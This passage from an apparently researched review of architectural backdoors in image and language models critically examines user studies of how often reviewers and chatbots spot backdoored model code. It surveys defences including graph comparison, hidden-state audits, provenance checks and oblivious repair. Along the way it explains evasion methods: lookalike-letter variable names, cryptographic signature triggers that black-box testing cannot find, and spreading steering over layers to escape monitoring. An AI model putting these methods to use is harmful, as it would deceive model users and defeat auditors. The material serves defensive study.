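| GoogLeNet | VGG | 0 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| MobileNetV2 | MNASNet | 0 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
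| Swin Transformer | MaxViT | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | | 12 of 36 (33%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

These totals match the two percentages in the abstract. However, the paper prints the second total as 10, and its text gives "10 out of 55 cases". Those 55 cases include 25 viewings of clean models, which had no backdoor to find. Childress and colleagues later describe the 37% as the share of professional reviewers who noticed the backdoor, but the participants were students, and the 37% is a share of viewings, not people.

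The 33% figure is weak evidence of whether backdoors deter people from choosing a model, because each pair contained two different architectures. When ten people compared backdoor-free versions of MobileNetV3 and ViT, all ten chose ViT. Participants mostly said they chose based on simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

How often people found a backdoor depended heavily on its design. The one in GoogLeNet reads only the model's output, and one viewer in eight found it. The one in Swin Transformer has variables named with Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like an ordinary "x". The code editor highlighted these letters and showed a warning, but only one viewer in six found the backdoor.

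Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 times they viewed a clean model. They most often suspected standard code that downloads trained weights from a link. This was reasonable, since downloaded weights can also contain a backdoor, but it didn't help anyone find the architectural one. In about half the cases where participants identified a real backdoor, they had little confidence in their answer.

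The results are very uncertain because there were so few participants. If the 30 viewings had been independent, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 22% to 54%. But the same people reviewed several models, so the viewings weren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal and add that talking to an interviewer during the task may have influenced the participants.

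Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study with 14 people: one master's student, ten PhD students and three industry professionals. The first part was a better test of preference because participants compared clean and backdoored versions of the same model. They had 15 minutes to review four files, two for Qwen3-VL and two for BLIP. Eight participants preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL code, ten preferred the backdoored BLIP code, and nobody raised a security concern.

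The researchers then described how such a backdoor works and gave participants five more minutes. One person found the mechanism in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. The backdoor made up about 1% to 1.5% of each file. Participants had an easier task than a real reviewer in that they received only the relevant files rather than a whole repository to search, but a real reviewer might spend much longer than 20 minutes.

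This study doesn't show that people prefer backdoored code. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, eight or more would have picked the backdoored Qwen3-VL about 40% of the time, and ten or more would have picked the backdoored BLIP about 9% of the time. The detection rate of one in 14 has a 95% interval of about 1% to 31%, which overlaps the first study's interval. Together, the studies suggest that a quick review often misses these backdoors, but they can't show how often a trained security reviewer would miss them.

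Langford and colleagues' claim that language models did better than people is based on a January 2024 test of GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They gave both models the code for the six backdoored classifiers and two clean ones, using three prompts. Bard identified three of the six backdoors with each of the first two prompts and two with the third, while GPT-3.5 missed nearly all of them. The claim therefore depends on Bard's results, and with only six backdoors to find, its best rate of 50% is not clearly better than the participants' 37%.

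False alarms varied with the prompt. Bard named five harmless components in the clean ResNet and four in the clean ViT when asked whether anything was suspicious, but none in either when asked to identify a backdoor. Both language models are badly out of date, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones could find.

### Checking the graph automatically

Bober-Irizar and colleagues propose rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from the input to the output. They didn't test this, and the result would depend on how strictly the defender defined "direct". If the rule covered only paths without learned weights, their backdoored AlexNet would pass, because it has no such path.

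A broader rule against connections from the image to any late layer would catch that backdoor. But it would also reject some legitimate networks that carry early information forward, and it would miss the GoogLeNet backdoor, which has no direct connection to the image. Langford and colleagues show that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor.

They suggest searching only the places where an attacker who doesn't know the final weights could put a detector, such as the input, the output or a frozen layer. The defender can trace the data from these places and check that nothing alters it on the way to the trainable layers. This should leave less code to inspect, but it assumes the victim will retrain the model. If the victim uses the released weights, the attacker knows what the internal numbers mean and can hide a detector among them, as Küchler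 and colleagues did in their attack on batches.

Another proposed defence is to forbid long chains of operations without learned weights, since precise detectors need such chains. This would also flag Mish, a legitimate activation function made from several fixed operations, so the defender would need a list of exceptions. Banning particular logic gates would be infeasible, because the number of ways to build a gate grows exponentially with the number of operations.

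A defender could instead calculate the range of values that each component can produce. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest doing this with interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of possible inputs and works out the range after each operation. For $x$ between 0 and 1, a learned neuron that computes $wx+b$ with $w = 2$ and $b = -1$ has a range of −1 to 1. If training changes $w$ to 5, the range becomes −1 to 4. A fixed detector has the same range whatever the weights are.

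With the illustrative constants used earlier, each of the checkerboard detector's two averages can reach about 224. The method treats them as independent, which gives a maximum score of about 50,000. The true maximum is about 12,400, because the same nine pixels can't be all white and all black at once. Even this loose estimate would identify a component that can produce very large values and never changes with training. But many ordinary components also have fixed limits. For example, a sigmoid function always gives a value between 0 and 1, just as a logic gate does. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates for this method.

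Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a certain set can activate a suspicious branch. Childress and colleagues report that current tools run out of time or become too imprecise for models with more than about 10 million weights. BERT has more than ten times that many. The proofs also usually cover only inputs very close to a clean example. If a proof allows only tiny changes to each pixel, it may not cover an image with a checkerboard trigger, which changes just nine pixels but can turn them from grey to pure black or white.

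### Comparing a graph with a trusted one

The most direct check is to compare the model with a trusted reference. The defender exports the model's graph and looks for operations that are not in the graph of the intended architecture. This can reveal operations added by a malicious export tool or compiler, if the defender checks the final version of the model. In Briglia and colleagues' study, using software to compare the clean and backdoored files would have shown participants which lines differed.

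To compare a model's graph with a reference, the defender needs a reference that the attacker didn't supply, and one may not exist for a new architecture. Optimisers and harmless edits also change graphs, so someone has to explain each difference or accept some risk. Childress and colleagues recommend this comparison as a quick first step but don't give a measured detection or false-alarm rate. They warn that it can miss backdoors spread across many parts of a network.

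Automatic scanners already look for suspicious graphs in public models. According to Childress and colleagues, Guardian, a tool from the security company Protect AI, scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. These totals probably cover many kinds of problem, since Childress and colleagues mention only 57 suspect ONNX graphs elsewhere in their survey. One flagged file was SoccerTwos.onnx.

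The survey describes the scanner's findings inconsistently. It calls them the first confirmed examples of such backdoors in public models, but elsewhere says that no public analysis has shown that the suspicious branches can be triggered. The second description is safer because a strange branch in a graph may have a harmless purpose.

### Watching the model while it runs

In their abstract, Briglia and colleagues propose auditing the executable logic distributed with a model. The audit they tested monitors the model's hidden states, the numbers each layer passes to the next, and flags unusual changes in them rather than scanning the code.

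Steering can make one layer's output point in a different direction from the previous layer's. The audit measures this with cosine similarity, the comparison that FLTrust applies to updates:

$$\psi(x)=\left[\cos(\phi_0,\phi_1),\ \cos(\phi_1,\phi_2),\ \ldots,\ \cos(\phi_{L-1},\phi_L)\right]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the hidden state after layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers. Suppose one layer gives (1, 0) and the next normally gives (0.9, 0.1). Their similarity is about 0.99. If the backdoor adds (0, 3), the second state becomes (0.9, 3.1) and the similarity falls to about 0.28.

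The researchers trained an Isolation Forest on these measurements from clean inputs. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats an example as unusual if only a few splits are needed to separate it from the rest. When the audit raised an alarm, they identified the word that had contributed most and checked whether removing or correcting it cleared the alarm.

| Task and model | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Trigger identified as main cause | Alarm cleared by removing or correcting it |
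|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image search, BLIP | 92.4% | 9.93% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| Refusal, Qwen3-VL | 100% | 2.6% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

These detection rates are good, but the false alarms would be a problem in a busy service. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million requests would include 100 with the trigger. At BLIP's rates, the audit would flag about 92 of them, along with roughly 99,000 clean requests. At Qwen3-VL's rates, it would flag all 100 and about 26,000 clean requests. The operator could make the alarms more useful by looking for a word that keeps appearing as the main cause.

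Like STRIP, the audit can't find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. The researchers tested it only on their own steering attacks, which change a single layer, and they acknowledge that an attacker could spread the change across several layers to make it less visible. A backdoor that alters only the final scores, like one of Langford and colleagues' designs, would leave the hidden states unchanged, so it should escape the audit.

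### Triggers that testing cannot find

Better testing may not solve the problem, because an attacker can use cryptography to make a trigger practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) do this with digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Creating a valid signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

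The attacker adds a signature checker to the model and keeps the secret key. The backdoored model is then

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}y_{\text{target}} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f(x)$ is the normal model's answer. For example, a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A 512-bit signature could fit into the last binary digit of 512 of them, changing each by at most one step out of 255. The signature covers the rest of the image, so every image needs a new one. Someone who captured one triggered image could not use its signature to trigger the backdoor with a different picture.

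This backdoor is black-box undetectable. A defender who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with the original available for comparison, so random testing and trigger searches both fail. The guarantee holds only if the signature scheme is secure, the secret key stays secret, and the defender's computing power is realistic. The trigger can still be fragile, since JPEG compression would probably destroy a signature hidden in the last digits of the pixel values.

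Someone who reads the model's definition could still find the backdoor, even though it is black-box undetectable. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that the signature checker is an extra piece of the network. Comparing the network with a trusted graph could reveal the checker, and the defender could then delete it without finding a trigger.

White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, because it means the defender can't tell whether a model has a backdoor even by examining the complete model and its training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for two simple types of model whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers in a special way and then trains the model normally. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem related to lattice-based cryptography for one type of model, and a difficult version of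 a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis for the other. Researchers believe that solving either problem is infeasible but haven't proved it.

These white-box backdoors are in the weights, so they don't show that an added operation can be hidden from someone reading the graph. A victim who drew new random numbers and retrained the model would remove these backdoors. The signature backdoor can survive retraining, but it is visible in the model's definition.

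Childress and colleagues describe a related attack in which Draguns and colleagues (2024) build an encrypted trigger and its effect into a language model. Even latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states during training to bring out hidden behaviour, can't reliably activate this backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to stop it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that this is possible when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. The defender runs the model on other inputs and uses its outputs to work out the answer for the original input.

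The simplest case is a linear function, for which

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

for any number $r$. Suppose the correct answer is always $3x$, and a backdoored model gives it for every input except 7, where it answers 100. To find the answer for 7, the defender picks a random $r$, such as 20, and asks the model about 27 and 20. The answers are 81 and 60, and the difference is 21, which is correct. The model never receives the trigger. If a few other inputs also give wrong answers, the defender can repeat the calculation with different random numbers and combine the results.

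The defence doesn't require access to the model's weights or code, so it applies whether the backdoor is in the weights or the architecture. But the model must be accurate on most inputs, and the correct answers must be close to a linear or polynomial function. A second method builds a repaired model for all inputs at once, and requires the correct answers to be close to a function made up of a few strong wave-like patterns.

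Image classification may not meet these conditions, since adding a photograph of a cat to one of a truck doesn't produce an image whose label is the sum of "cat" and "truck". The result shows that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed, but it doesn't guarantee a defence for the image and language models that researchers have attacked.

Langford and colleagues tested a less formal version of the same idea, which they call a weight sandbox. The defender adds one small trainable layer before the model and another after it. If the first layer changes each pixel from $x$ to $0.8x+0.1$, a white pixel's value drops from 1 to 0.9, so a detector triggered only by a value of exactly 1 no longer responds. The backdoor remains, but the attacker doesn't know what input would now activate it.

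The paper reports that even simple layers disrupted the backdoors while preserving accuracy. Elsewhere, it says that accuracy fell slightly and the backdoor was only partly disabled, but gives no figures for either. The method should also work less well against trigger detectors that tolerate small changes. Text is harder to protect this way because a detector can read the token numbers before any trainable layer changes them.

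### Knowing where a model came from

Because inspection is unreliable, Langford and colleagues conclude that users can fully trust a model only if they know its provenance, meaning the origin of every part of it. Those parts include the architecture, the software that compiled it, the training data and the weights.

Current habits make architectural backdoors difficult to find. Briglia and colleagues describe how a user loading a model from Hugging Face may have to turn on a setting that allows the provider's code to run. Models from Microsoft and Salesforce also require this setting, so users have little reason to find the request suspicious. A backdoored model definition can also arrive in an ordinary software package advertised as a way to make models faster.

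Signing the model definition, as Schulz and colleagues recommend for exported graphs, can show who published it. A reproducible build adds another check, in which the publisher releases the source code and exact build instructions, and an independent person compiles the model from them. If the result is byte-for-byte identical to the published file, nobody has added an operation only to the published file. If the two differ, either the build was not fully reproducible or someone changed something.

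Both people could still get the same backdoored file if they used the same malicious compiler. Childress and colleagues also recommend diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler to check the first. For automatically designed networks, they suggest a tamper-evident record of every candidate architecture in the search. These measures can show that a model came from a particular definition and process. Someone still has to check that the definition was free of backdoors, and the user studies suggest that this step is easy to get wrong.

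### The missing benchmarks

Researchers can't yet say which of these defences works best, because they have no common set of architectural backdoors to test them on. Childress and colleagues found that the main public benchmarks concentrate on poisoned data and altered weights. In their list, BackdoorBench has a few simple structural triggers but no backdoors added by a compiler or spread across several branches. TrojanZoo and BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for language models, are listed with no structural attacks.

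Their account of TrojAI, a US government programme, is less clear. In one passage, they say that its 15th round was the first public benchmark to include models with hidden branches, but in their summary tables they describe its coverage of structural backdoors as minimal and its main focus as data and weights. They consider the coverage too limited to measure progress.

Most studies have used small collections of models that the researchers built themselves. For instance, Briglia and colleagues tested their audit on two of their own attacks. The proposals to reject direct paths or check output ranges were published without tests. A useful benchmark would include clean models with unusual designs, so researchers could measure false alarms as well as missed backdoors.

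Childress and colleagues want new benchmarks to include backdoors with several branches, backdoors that appear only after compilation, and tests of whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning on a new task. They also propose labelling every malicious operation in the test models so that researchers could check whether a repair removed the whole backdoor or left some branches behind.
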